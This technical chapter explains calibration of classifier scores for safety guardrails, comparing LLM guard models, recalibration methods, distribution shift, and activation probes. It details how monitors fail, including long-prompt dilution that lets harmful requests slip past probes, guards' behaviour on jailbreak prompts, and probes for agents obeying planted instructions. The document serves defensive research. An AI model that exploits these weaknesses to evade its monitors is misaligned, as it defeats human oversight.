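The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how often each score occurs. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap. The conservative calibration error (CCE) is the largest overestimate, and a classifier with a CCE of zero or less never overestimates. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced the CCE for monitors that estimate whether a robot's safety proof still applies, where overconfidence is dangerous but underconfidence only causes a false alarm. The CCE therefore suits predicates that push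 towards permission, such as IdentityMatched. For FraudSuspected, the dangerous error is an underestimate, so the measure should be the largest underestimate instead.

Exact scores rarely repeat, so in practice people sort cases into bins and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of true cases. Here are ten customers in three bins:

| Scores | Customers | Mean score | Genuine | Share genuine | Score minus share |
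| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| middle | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| high | 4 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.15 |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.18$. The MCE is 0.50 because two honest customers have scores that are much too low. The CCE is 0.15 because one impostor has a high score. If that impostor had been an honest customer, the CCE would be −0.05 and the classifier would count as conservative.

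Ten cases are obviously too few, but the problem does not go away with more. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can reliably estimate the ECE of a classifier whose scores vary continuously. They propose the Cutoff Calibration Error instead:

$$\sup_I \left| \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - s)\,\mathbf{1}\{s \in I\}\right] \right|$$

The Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest net gap over any interval $I$ of scores, weighted by the share of cases in the interval. For the ten customers it is 0.12, which comes from the low and middle bins together. It suits thresholds, since "0.9 and above" is an interval. If it is small, no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can improve decisions at a threshold by more than twice that amount, on a scale where the worst loss is 1. It can also be estimated from data, but the guarantee is loose. With 10,000 cases and 95%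 confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 0.22. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, which is also meant to be possible to estimate and useful for decisions.

### What a low average can hide

Suppose a harm classifier scores 1,000 requests. It gives 950 harmless requests a score of 0 and the other 50 a score of 0.9, but only 30 of those 50 are harmful. The scores that lead to a block are 30 percentage points too high, yet the ECE is only $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$, because the 950 harmless requests make up 95% of the average and add no error. ECE can also be low when harm is rare. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a classifier that scores every request at 0 has an ECE of 0.01 but misses every harmful request.

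The average can also hide poor calibration on some groups of cases. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on responses that ten language models gave to jailbreak prompts. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation in newer guards. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had an average ECE of 13.8% over seven test sets, but 3.2% on one and 26.9% on another.

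Cases with the same calibrated score can have different true probabilities. Suppose the identity classifier gives 0.93 to a thousand customers, half with old accounts, of whom 99% are genuine, and half with new accounts, of whom 87% are genuine. The score is calibrated, since 93% are genuine overall. A shop that wants at least 90% certainty should accept the old accounts and check the new ones, but no threshold on the score can separate them. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues call this spread of true probabilities the grouping loss and measure it as a variance. Reducing it requires more information about each case, such as the age of the account.

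### Why a fixed threshold needs less than calibration

A rule with a fixed threshold $\tau$ depends only on whether the score is at or above $\tau$. If $g$ is any strictly increasing function, then

$$s \ge \tau \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(s) \ge g(\tau)$$

so moving the threshold can undo any distortion that keeps the scores in order. Suppose that the shop finds its identity classifier overconfident and applies a standard correction that takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.93 becomes 0.78, and the threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.75. If the shop changes both, exactly the same customers get their refunds. If it corrects the scores and leaves the threshold at 0.90, it starts to block customers it used to accept, and better calibration has changed the guardrail's error rates without anyone deciding to.

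The rule needs a known false positive rate and false negative rate at $\tau$, and some reason to expect them to stay the same in use. The shop can measure both on labelled cases without knowing what a score of 0.93 means. Some changes that ruin calibration leave these rates unchanged. If impostors become twice as common but look the same as before, the classifier will still accept the same share of them, though its formerly calibrated scores will all be too high.

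Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, show that a system can control its false positives this way. They had language models score emails for phishing, and compared each new email's score with those of 2,000 known legitimate emails. The system flags an email only if at most about 1% of the legitimate ones score as high. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, it flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails in the test, while a threshold tuned in the usual way to the same 1% target flagged 4.0%. The stricter cut-off also caught fewer phishing emails, 87.5% compared with 93.8%. The method uses only the order of the scores, and the number it compares with 1% is a share of legitimate emails, not a probability of phishing.

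The classifier with scores of 0.76 and 0.74 is useful for a safety decision even though the numerical values of its scores mean little, at least when someone has measured where to put the threshold. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) starts from the opposite principle, that a risk score is useful for a safety decision only if its numerical value means something.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues raise a better objection. They prove that when the true share $c(p)$ never falls as the score rises, the right threshold on the raw scores gives decisions as good as those from recalibrated scores. But they point out that finding this threshold from $c(p)$ takes the same labelled data as recalibrating. Recalibration also works when $c(p)$ goes up and down, unlike a single threshold on the raw scores. These are good reasons to calibrate if the data is available, but a low ECE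 still doesn't replace measuring the errors at $\tau$.

### When the number itself matters

**Thresholds derived from costs.** Suppose paying an impostor costs a shop 90 dollars and turning away an honest customer costs it 10. The shop should then pay only if the probability that the customer is genuine is at least 0.9. A designer who sets the rule's threshold at 0.9 for this reason is treating the score as a probability, so the score must be calibrated. If only 80% of the customers scored 0.93 are genuine, paying them costs an average of $0.2 \times 90 = 18$ dollars each, while refusing them would cost $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. The rule pays them because 0.93 is above the threshold, so the shop loses 10 dollars more per customer than if it had refused them.

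Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a general formula for the loss at score $p$. When $p$ and $c(p)$ are on opposite sides of $t^*$, the threshold derived from the costs, the loss is the sum of the two costs, multiplied by $|c(p) - t^*|$. Otherwise, the loss is zero. A score of 0.99 that means 0.94 therefore does no harm here, because both values are above 0.9. Even in this case, the shop's scores need to be calibrated only well enough to put each customer on the correct side of 0.9.

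Moving a threshold no longer corrects for miscalibration once a guardrail multiplies scores, as PL-Guard can do through its probabilistic rules. Suppose the shop multiplies the identity score by the probability that there is no fraud. Customer A has 0.9 and 0.5, which gives 0.45, and customer B has 0.7 and 0.7, which gives 0.49, so B looks safer. If the identity classifier is overconfident and a score of $s$ really means a probability of $s^2$, the correct products are about 0.41 for A and 0.34 for B. A is therefore safer, but no threshold on the original products can accept A and reject B.

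This is the strongest of the four cases for calibration, although multiplying also assumes that the predicates are independent. A designer can still measure the error rates of the final product and set a threshold on it, but this leaves A and B in the wrong order.

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, by ranking ability and by F1, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flagged cases that are harmful. They used a threshold of 0.5 for every guard when computing F1. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best ranking score, at 94.1 out of 100 against 92.7 for LLaDA-Guard, but LLaDA-Guard had the higher F1, at 84.9 against 82.8. LLaDA-Guard was also better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.8%.

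A buyer who plans to leave the threshold at 0.5 should look at the F1 score. A buyer with enough labelled cases to set a separate threshold for each guard can compare how much harm each one catches at the same false positive rate, and then calibration doesn't matter. It does matter if the buyer later replaces the classifier and keeps the old threshold.

A classifier can abstain usefully without being calibrated. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that recalibration which keeps the scores in order does little for accuracy on the cases the classifier still decides. If a guardrail refers the least confident 10% of cases to a person, only the order of the scores determines which cases those are. A policy such as "refer any case with more than a 5% chance of error" needs calibration, because it treats the score as a probability.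 Calibration also helps to predict how many errors will remain among the cases that the guardrail decides by itself.

### Reading a score from a language model

A guard built on a language model produces words, so getting a score from it takes an extra step. Liu and colleagues, like PL-Guard, rescale the probabilities of the label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", so that they add up to 1. The model computes these probabilities from logits, which are raw numbers for every possible next token. To make the label come next, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, append the beginning of an answer in which only the label is missing. If the model reasons before it answers, they let it finish reasoning first.

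The simpler alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. This may be the only option for customers of closed models, since *CorrectGuard* (2026) notes that standard interfaces generally don't expose token probabilities for arbitrary outputs. Stated confidence tends to be coarse. Bista and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values for nearly 40,000 emails, with none between 0.3 and 0.7, and that GPT-4o used 10.

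Such coarse scores are hard to use when false positives must be rare. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, classify text as safe or unsafe without reasoning first. At a false positive rate of 1%, the token scores caught 30.6% of unsafe cases and the stated confidence caught 10.0%. The two kinds of score put cases in broadly the same order, but the stated confidence had so few distinct values that there was often no threshold near the desired rate. Asking the model several times and averaging its answers helps. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three answers, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105, and the share of bad emails caught under their 1% limit rose from 28.5% to 73.2%.

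### Repairing the scores

Four common repairs leave the classifier alone and rescale its output.

| Method | What it does | Needs labelled cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | divides the logits by one number, $T$ | yes |
| Platt scaling | fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters | yes |
| Isotonic regression | fits a staircase that never goes down | yes |
| Contextual calibration | corrects for the model's answer to an empty input | no |

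In temperature scaling, a $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. People choose the $T$ that makes the labels of held-out cases most probable. The square-root correction in the refund example is temperature scaling with $T = 2$. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same.

Platt scaling replaces $s$ with $\sigma(as + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the squashing function from the toxicity classifiers above and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled cases. It works well if the true curve has roughly that shape. Rossellini and colleagues construct a case where it doesn't and Platt scaling fails to calibrate the scores even with unlimited data. Isotonic regression assumes only that the true share never falls as the score rises, and they prove that its Cutoff Calibration Error shrinks towards zero as the data grows. The drawback is that each flat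 step of the staircase gives many cases the same score.

Contextual calibration corrects for the bias a guard has before it receives any content. Given a single space as the prompt, the original Llama Guard assigned a probability of 75.5% to "safe", while one version of Nvidia's Aegis guard assigned only 29.4%. The method divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank prompt. If Llama Guard gives a prompt 0.60 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe", the results are $0.60/0.755 = 0.79$ and $0.40/0.245 = 1.63$. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.5 the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe".

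Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling and contextual calibration on their nine guards, with modest results. Temperature scaling cut the average ECE of the original Llama Guard on responses from 22.7% to 19.4%. MD-Judge had the lowest ECE on responses at 11.4%, but temperature scaling raised it to 14.5% and contextual calibration raised it to 33.3%. One likely reason is that most of the test sets had no separate cases for fitting, so they fitted each guard's temperature on one small set and applied it to all the others.

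Successful recalibration may also change very little. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detector for attacks on language models, reports that isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.0081 to 0.0016. The Brier score fell only from 0.0158 to 0.0153. It is the average squared difference between score and truth, so it also reflects how well the scores separate the cases. In the email experiment, neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression changed Claude Sonnet 4's results, with 4.0% of legitimate emails flagged each time. Rescaling 11 distinct scores gives at most 11 new scores in the same order, and the cut-off still fell between the same two.

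### ResponseGuard and the guard that reasons

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards for assistants that handle both text and images. ResponseGuard, which Na built, reads the request, the response and any image in a single pass and outputs one harm score. GuardReasoner-VL writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. They detect harmful responses about equally well, with F1 scores of 77.3 and 76.6.

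ResponseGuard has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduces it to 1.5%. In contrast, 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores are at 0 or 1. If the operator will tolerate false positives on only 1% of harmless content, GuardReasoner-VL keeps only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. The harmless cases it gets wrong have the same extreme scores as the harmful ones, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most of the harmful cases.

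The problem here is that the scores have almost no resolution, though Na discusses it under calibration. Suppose a guard gives only 0 and 1, and each verdict is right 83% of the time. Replacing the scores with 0.17 and 0.83 would calibrate it perfectly, but the operator would still have only two scores and nothing to tune. Na also credits calibration for the drop in ResponseGuard's error rate from 17.2% to 5.5% when it refers the less confident half of cases elsewhere. That calculation uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same before the temperature correction.

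Na tested one reasoning guard and reports no comparable recall for ResponseGuard at the 1% limit, but Chegini and colleagues had already found the same pattern more widely. Their fine-tuned Llama model caught 40.0% of unsafe cases at that limit without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy. They also stopped another Llama model's reasoning after each token and measured the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned toward the wrong answer.

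Reasoning helped on one test of whether answers about Covid-19 were faithful to their sources. Again at a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the two scores raised recall to 79.2%. Neither accuracy nor ECE would have predicted these results, so a designer who needs a strict limit on false positives has to measure recall at that limit.

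### Calibrated to which labels

Every measure in this section compares scores with labels, and the labels may not match the predicate in the rule. Bista and colleagues asked their models for the probability of phishing, but 71.3% of the emails that counted as positive were ordinary spam. A model that correctly gave ordinary spam low phishing scores would look badly calibrated on this data, and recalibrating it would push its scores towards the probability of "phishing or spam". Lek and colleagues also had to merge labels, treating "toxic", "harmful", "violates the policy" and "should be refused" as "unsafe".

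The guard's score may also measure something other than what the rule is meant to test. Liu and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify the safety of a response that was just a single space. Its average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. An empty response can't be harmful, so the score depended partly on the prompt. On data where harmful prompts usually get harmful responses, such a guard could look well calibrated and still block a polite refusal.

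Disputed predicates may have no single correct label. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on AI image generators, checks its probabilities against how often human annotators apply a label, and fits its decision thresholds separately. This is sensible, but it changes what the score means. If three in five annotators call an image harmful, a score of 0.6 can be an accurate forecast of what a random annotator would say. Someone must still decide whether the guardrail should block the image. A score for TargetDiscriminated has the same limitation if lawyers disagree about who counts as a civilian.

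Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose the shop gives 1,000 customers an identity score of 0.95 and 50 of them are impostors, so the score is exactly right. The shop learns of an impostor only when the real customer complains, which happens in 20 of the 50 cases, and it labels the other 30 as genuine. Its records show 980 genuine customers out of 1,000. An engineer who recalibrates on those records will raise the score from 0.95 to 0.98, and the measured calibration error will fall to zero.

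## How calibration decays when conditions change

Even with correct labels, the shop can calibrate its classifier only on past customers. The calibration error and the error rates at a threshold describe those customers and the version of the classifier that scored them, and the customers or the classifier can change later. Below, $x$ is everything the classifier receives about a case, $s = f(x)$ is its score, and $Y$, as before, is whether the predicate is true.

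| What changes | In symbols | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs | $P(x)$ changes, $P(Y \mid x)$ stays the same | The shop advertises widely, and more customers have new accounts |
| How common the predicate is | $P(Y)$ changes, $P(x \mid Y)$ stays the same | Impostors become twice as common but look the same as before |
| What the inputs imply | $P(Y \mid x)$ changes | The shop decides that bulk returns by resellers now count as fraud |
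| The classifier | $f$ changes | The vendor releases a new version |

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, prevalence shift (or label shift) is a change in how common the predicate is, and concept shift is a change in what the inputs imply. Replacing the classifier can disrupt a rule just as badly, although it isn't a shift because the cases stay the same.

A change in inputs alone can spoil calibration, even when each kind of customer is exactly as likely to be genuine as before, because one score covers many kinds of customer. Of the thousand customers above with an identity score of 0.93, half have old accounts (99% genuine) and half have new ones (87% genuine). If new accounts grow to 80% of that group, the share of genuine customers falls to $0.2 \times 99 + 0.8 \times 87 = 89.4\%$. A shop that wants 90% certainty should then no longer pay this group automatically, although the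 classifier has not changed. A classifier can also do worse on inputs unlike any in its training data, which is the problem in most of the experiments below.

Concept shift is the hardest to notice. On the day the shop redefines fraud, the same customers send the same requests and get the same scores, so nothing in the guardrail's logs changes, and the shop can detect the problem only by collecting new labels.

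### Correcting for prevalence

A change in prevalence is the one shift with an exact correction. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, meaning the share of cases in which the predicate is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the predicate is true, given a score, are

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid s)}{P(Y=0 \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If true cases still look like the old true cases and false ones like the old false ones, the first fraction on the right stays the same. Only the prior odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, change. So if the score was calibrated at prevalence $\pi$, the right probability $p'$ at a new prevalence $\pi'$ satisfies

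$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose an engineer calibrates a harm classifier on data in which 10% of requests are harmful, then uses it on traffic in which 1% are. A score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7 in the calibration data. The prior odds of harm were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 99, which is smaller by a factor of 11. The odds for a request with that score are therefore 3 to 77, so its probability of being harmful is $3/80 = 0.0375$ rather than 0.30.

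Whether the threshold should move depends on why the engineer chose it. If the goal was to keep the false positive rate at 1%, the threshold can stay, since that rate does not depend on prevalence. If the goal was to block every request with at least a 30% chance of being harmful, the threshold on the old scores has to rise from 0.30 to 0.825.

Without the correction, IdentityMatched can wrongly permit payments when impostors become more common. If impostors go from 5% of customers to 10%, the prior odds that a customer is genuine fall from 19 to 9, and a score of 0.93 now means a probability of about 0.86. To keep paying only customers who are at least 90% likely to be genuine, the shop has to raise its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. The Patriot's criteria had a similar but much larger problem, because a track that matched them was far more likely to be friendly in a sky full of coalition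 aircraft than in a heavy missile attack.

The formula needs the new prevalence, and someone has to estimate it. One cheap method uses the share $q$ of cases in which the classifier asserts the predicate. If the true positive rate $t$ and the false positive rate $f$ have not changed, then

$$\pi' = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

ConceptGuard's best rule, for example, flagged 78.8% of harmful prompts and 21.6% of safe ones. If it flagged 22.2% of live traffic, the formula would put the prevalence at about 1%. But if the false positive rate had risen one point, to 22.6%, the rule would flag 23.2% of the same traffic, and the formula, still using 21.6%, would give 2.7%. When harm is rare, a small change in the harmless inputs can look like a large increase in harmful ones, so it's safer to estimate prevalence by labeling a random sample.

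The correction's bigger weakness is that it assumes only how common impostors are has changed. After a leak of customer data, impostors become more common and also have better details, so they score higher than before. At best, the correction accounts for the increase in impostors but not for their higher scores.

### Image classifiers away from home

Most evidence about the other shifts comes from image recognition, where researchers can alter the inputs and know that the labels are still correct. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison. It tested object-recognition networks on photographs distorted in 16 ways, each at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted photographs, gave a low ECE while the distortion was mild. Under heavier distortion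 the ECE rose considerably, though it was still lower than with no correction.

Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated. Five networks gave most of the benefit, and a single network with twice as many filters gave none of it, so the gain did not come from size alone. With most methods, networks trained on handwritten digits still gave confident answers when shown pictures of letters, for which no answer could be right.

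Artificial blur may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain, and wildlife photographs from new places. In two of the medical tasks, the scanner, the patients and the prevalence of disease all changed together, so the odds correction could have fixed only part of the miscalibration.

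The study's most useful finding is that adding a few pictures unrelated to the task (photographs of textures) to the calibration set made every standard recalibration method more robust. One plausible reason is that the fit then has to give low confidence to unfamiliar pictures, which an ordinary calibration set doesn't require. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, with or without shift. Ensembles helped again, and worked best when the researchers recalibrated each member before averaging and left the textures out of the calibration set. Newer methods designed for shift didn't reliably beat the simple ones.

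These gains often came with worse calibration on ordinary cases. A designer who expects shift has to decide how much of the scores' accuracy on those cases to give up in exchange, and for a guardrail at one company's help desk, it may be sensible not to give up any.

The shift can also be too large for any of this. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained image encoders on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures, with a simple classifier on top of each encoder. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. On clean pictures, the classifiers were right 84% of the time on average, with an ECE of about 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covers the whole picture. Confidence fell much less than accuracy, so the classifiers became badly overconfident, and at the fifth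 level the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

The group had fitted temperatures on 400 clean pictures from each set. Applying them raised the average ECE at the third level of cloud from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The temperatures had very little to correct because the classifiers were already well calibrated on clean pictures, and no single number fitted on clean pictures can contain information about cloud. A different final classifier, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

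Choosing the classifier that is best calibrated under good conditions barely helps under bad ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 encoders by expected calibration error (ECE) on clean pictures and again at the third level of cloud. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, and found a $\tau$ of 0.07. That figure is imprecise with only 16 encoders, but agreement fell in the same way for noise and blur.

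The group also has a tentative explanation for the overconfidence. When the picture got worse, the satellite encoders' internal representations and confidence both changed less than those of the other encoders. On average, 14% of the satellite encoders' answers were wrong and confident even though the representation had changed a lot, compared with 6% for the others. This is a correlation across 15 encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had a stable representation but was the least overconfident.

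In a more natural test, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*) trained two networks to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They trained the networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. They fitted a separate temperature for each network and condition on CheXpert and used it unchanged on MIMIC-CXR.

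| Network and condition | Fitted temperature | ECE before and after | Confidence on wrong answers before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

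The ECE barely moved, while confidence on wrong answers rose in all four cases. That rise was inevitable, because a temperature below 1 pushes every score away from 0.5, at Stanford as much as anywhere else. The problem was that more confidence seemed justified because the networks looked underconfident on the home set, but it was not justified at the new hospital. The home set had only 202 X-rays, so the temperatures may have been inaccurate from the start.

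This would change a rule's decisions only at some thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, no decision changes. At 0.9, the ResNet's temperature for effusion raises a raw score of 0.84 to just above the threshold. The rule would then assert the predicate on weaker evidence than before, in a hospital where the scores were already less reliable.

The relationship between the inputs and the diagnosis may also have changed. The DenseNet ranked pneumothorax cases slightly better than the ResNet on CheXpert (an AUC of 0.935 against 0.914) but worse on MIMIC-CXR (0.810 against 0.836). It had focused on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 true cases it was most confident about, and in all 8 of its most confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the Stanford cases followed the insertion of a catheter on the right side, which would have made the location informative there. They present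 this explanation as only suggestive, and 26 images are too few to settle it. The group also handled labels differently, counting radiological findings marked "uncertain" as present in training but excluding such cases from the test on MIMIC-CXR.

### Language-model guards on unfamiliar prompts

For guard models, the first systematic measurement was the study of nine guards on twelve benchmarks that Liu and colleagues published in October 2024. Here are three of the guards on four of the seven sets of prompts, with the ECE in per cent:

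| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | SimpleSafetyTests | Aegis | HarmBench | Average of all seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 9.0 | 32.6 | 29.6 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 33.4 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| WildGuard | 33.8 | 4.4 | 12.0 | 6.3 | 14.4 |

Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%. WildGuard was far better calibrated than Llama Guard on HarmBench and far worse on OpenAI's dataset, so comparing their calibration makes little sense without naming the dataset.

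It is hard to say which kind of change produced this spread. The sets cover different topics and kinds of writing. They also have different shares of harmful prompts, and HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the only possible error on it is to call one safe. Different people labelled the sets under different policies. All three shifts are probably present, as they are when a company moves a guard from a benchmark to its own traffic.

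Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard had the highest F1, 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. The researchers read the ECE as a warning about reliability and report elsewhere that guards tend to be overconfident, but overconfidence can't explain most of this ECE. An F1 of 92.8% implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%, so even if WildGuard had given every wrong answer with full confidence, those answers would add only about 13 points to the ECE. If both figures follow the paper's definitions, the other 21 points or more must come from answers that were right more often than their confidence suggested.

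WildGuard would do well on such prompts at a threshold of 0.5. But a company that had set the threshold at 0.9 to avoid blocking harmless requests could miss many harmful ones, because WildGuard gives them low scores even when it classifies them correctly.

Some later results look much better, but their calibration and test data came from the same dataset. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that fitting a single temperature to each of four open models, used as content moderators, cut their ECE from between 12.5% and 19.8% to between 3.5% and 5.1%. The best temperatures were very high, from 5.7 to 8.1. At 5.9, a raw score of 0.99 shrinks to about 0.69, so these models had been severely overconfident. The test fitted each temperature on a random half of the data and measured the ECE on the other half. This shows that the fit doesn't depend on which cases happened to be in the sample, but not whether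 it holds under new conditions. When Liu and colleagues carried temperatures from one set of prompts to others, the gains were small and one guard's calibration got worse.

Training can help a bit. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training guards to give steadier scores when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. The training reduced the ECE of the Llama Guard models by 35 to 40%, but on one standard benchmark it was still between 0.23 and 0.29.

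Adding a second model to judge the first doesn't help much either. *CorrectGuard* evaluates models that estimate how likely a guardrail's decision is to be right. On 13 datasets that these models had not trained on, the best pairing of model and guardrail had an average ECE of 0.206. The estimates were better than assuming that the guardrail is always right, but an operator who sent cases to a person whenever the estimate fell below 90% would be relying on estimates that are typically off by 20 percentage points.

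Confident errors matter most for a rule, because no reasonable threshold stops them. Lek and colleagues therefore measure the share of cases that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. On benchmarks outside its training data, their LLaDA-Guard made few such errors, and Qwen3Guard made considerably more.

### Probes and the length of a prompt

Companies that run large models increasingly use activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. Probes add almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and also used short prompts to choose the thresholds. They then tested the probes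 on harmful requests buried in up to a million tokens of ordinary code.

| Probe | Missed, short harmful prompts | Missed, long harmful prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest average in any short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
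| Maximum over single tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

All five probes look about equally good on short prompts. The linear probe fails on long ones because it averages token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a harmful passage has 500 tokens and each scores 4 points above the surrounding text. The passage raises the average by 2 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by only about 0.002 in one of 900,000 tokens, which no threshold chosen on short prompts will detect. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights still have to add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so a long prompt can still dilute the passage's effect on the score.

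Taking the maximum score avoids the dilution but causes false positives on long prompts. A longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high, and the probe with 20 heads flagged four in five harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It did nearly as well as probes trained on long prompts, which were 22 times as expensive to train. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini.

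Engineers can understand and design for a shift like this one, but the repair is specific to that shift. The selected probe still missed 26% of harmful requests that developed over several turns of conversation, although its training data included some of those. The group concludes that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a better design.

An easier mistake to make is to set the threshold on tidy data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, chose thresholds that should have given 5% false alarms, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on harmless prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. These are the results for a simple linear probe on four open models:

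| Model | False alarms on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, threshold from real prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe raised two to four times as many false alarms as intended. With only 200 prompts, chance could raise a true rate of 5% to about 9%, but not to 12% or more. Collecting more Dolly prompts would not have solved the problem, since another detector in the same paper raised fewer false alarms when its thresholds came from an equally small sample of real prompts. The probe raised too many partly because its harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts, so it gave prompts of that kind unusually low scores.

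The last column shows the effect of setting the threshold on real prompts. False alarms returned to roughly 5% or below, but the share of attacks caught fell by 20 to 36 points. The probe's earlier detection rate was high partly because it was blocking far more harmless users than planned. A published detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate on realistic traffic. A statistical certificate based on Dolly would have failed along with the threshold.

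Calibration can also decay within a single benchmark. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes meant to detect when an AI agent is about to obey instructions planted in the data it reads. Gao ran each task ten times and counted a false alarm if the probe flagged any of the safe runs. Thresholds meant to limit the false alarm rate to 10% of tasks gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. Another probe had an AUC of 0.92 but, at its 5% threshold, detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent did obey. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such tasks in advance and considers 38 too few for a firm conclusion about detection.

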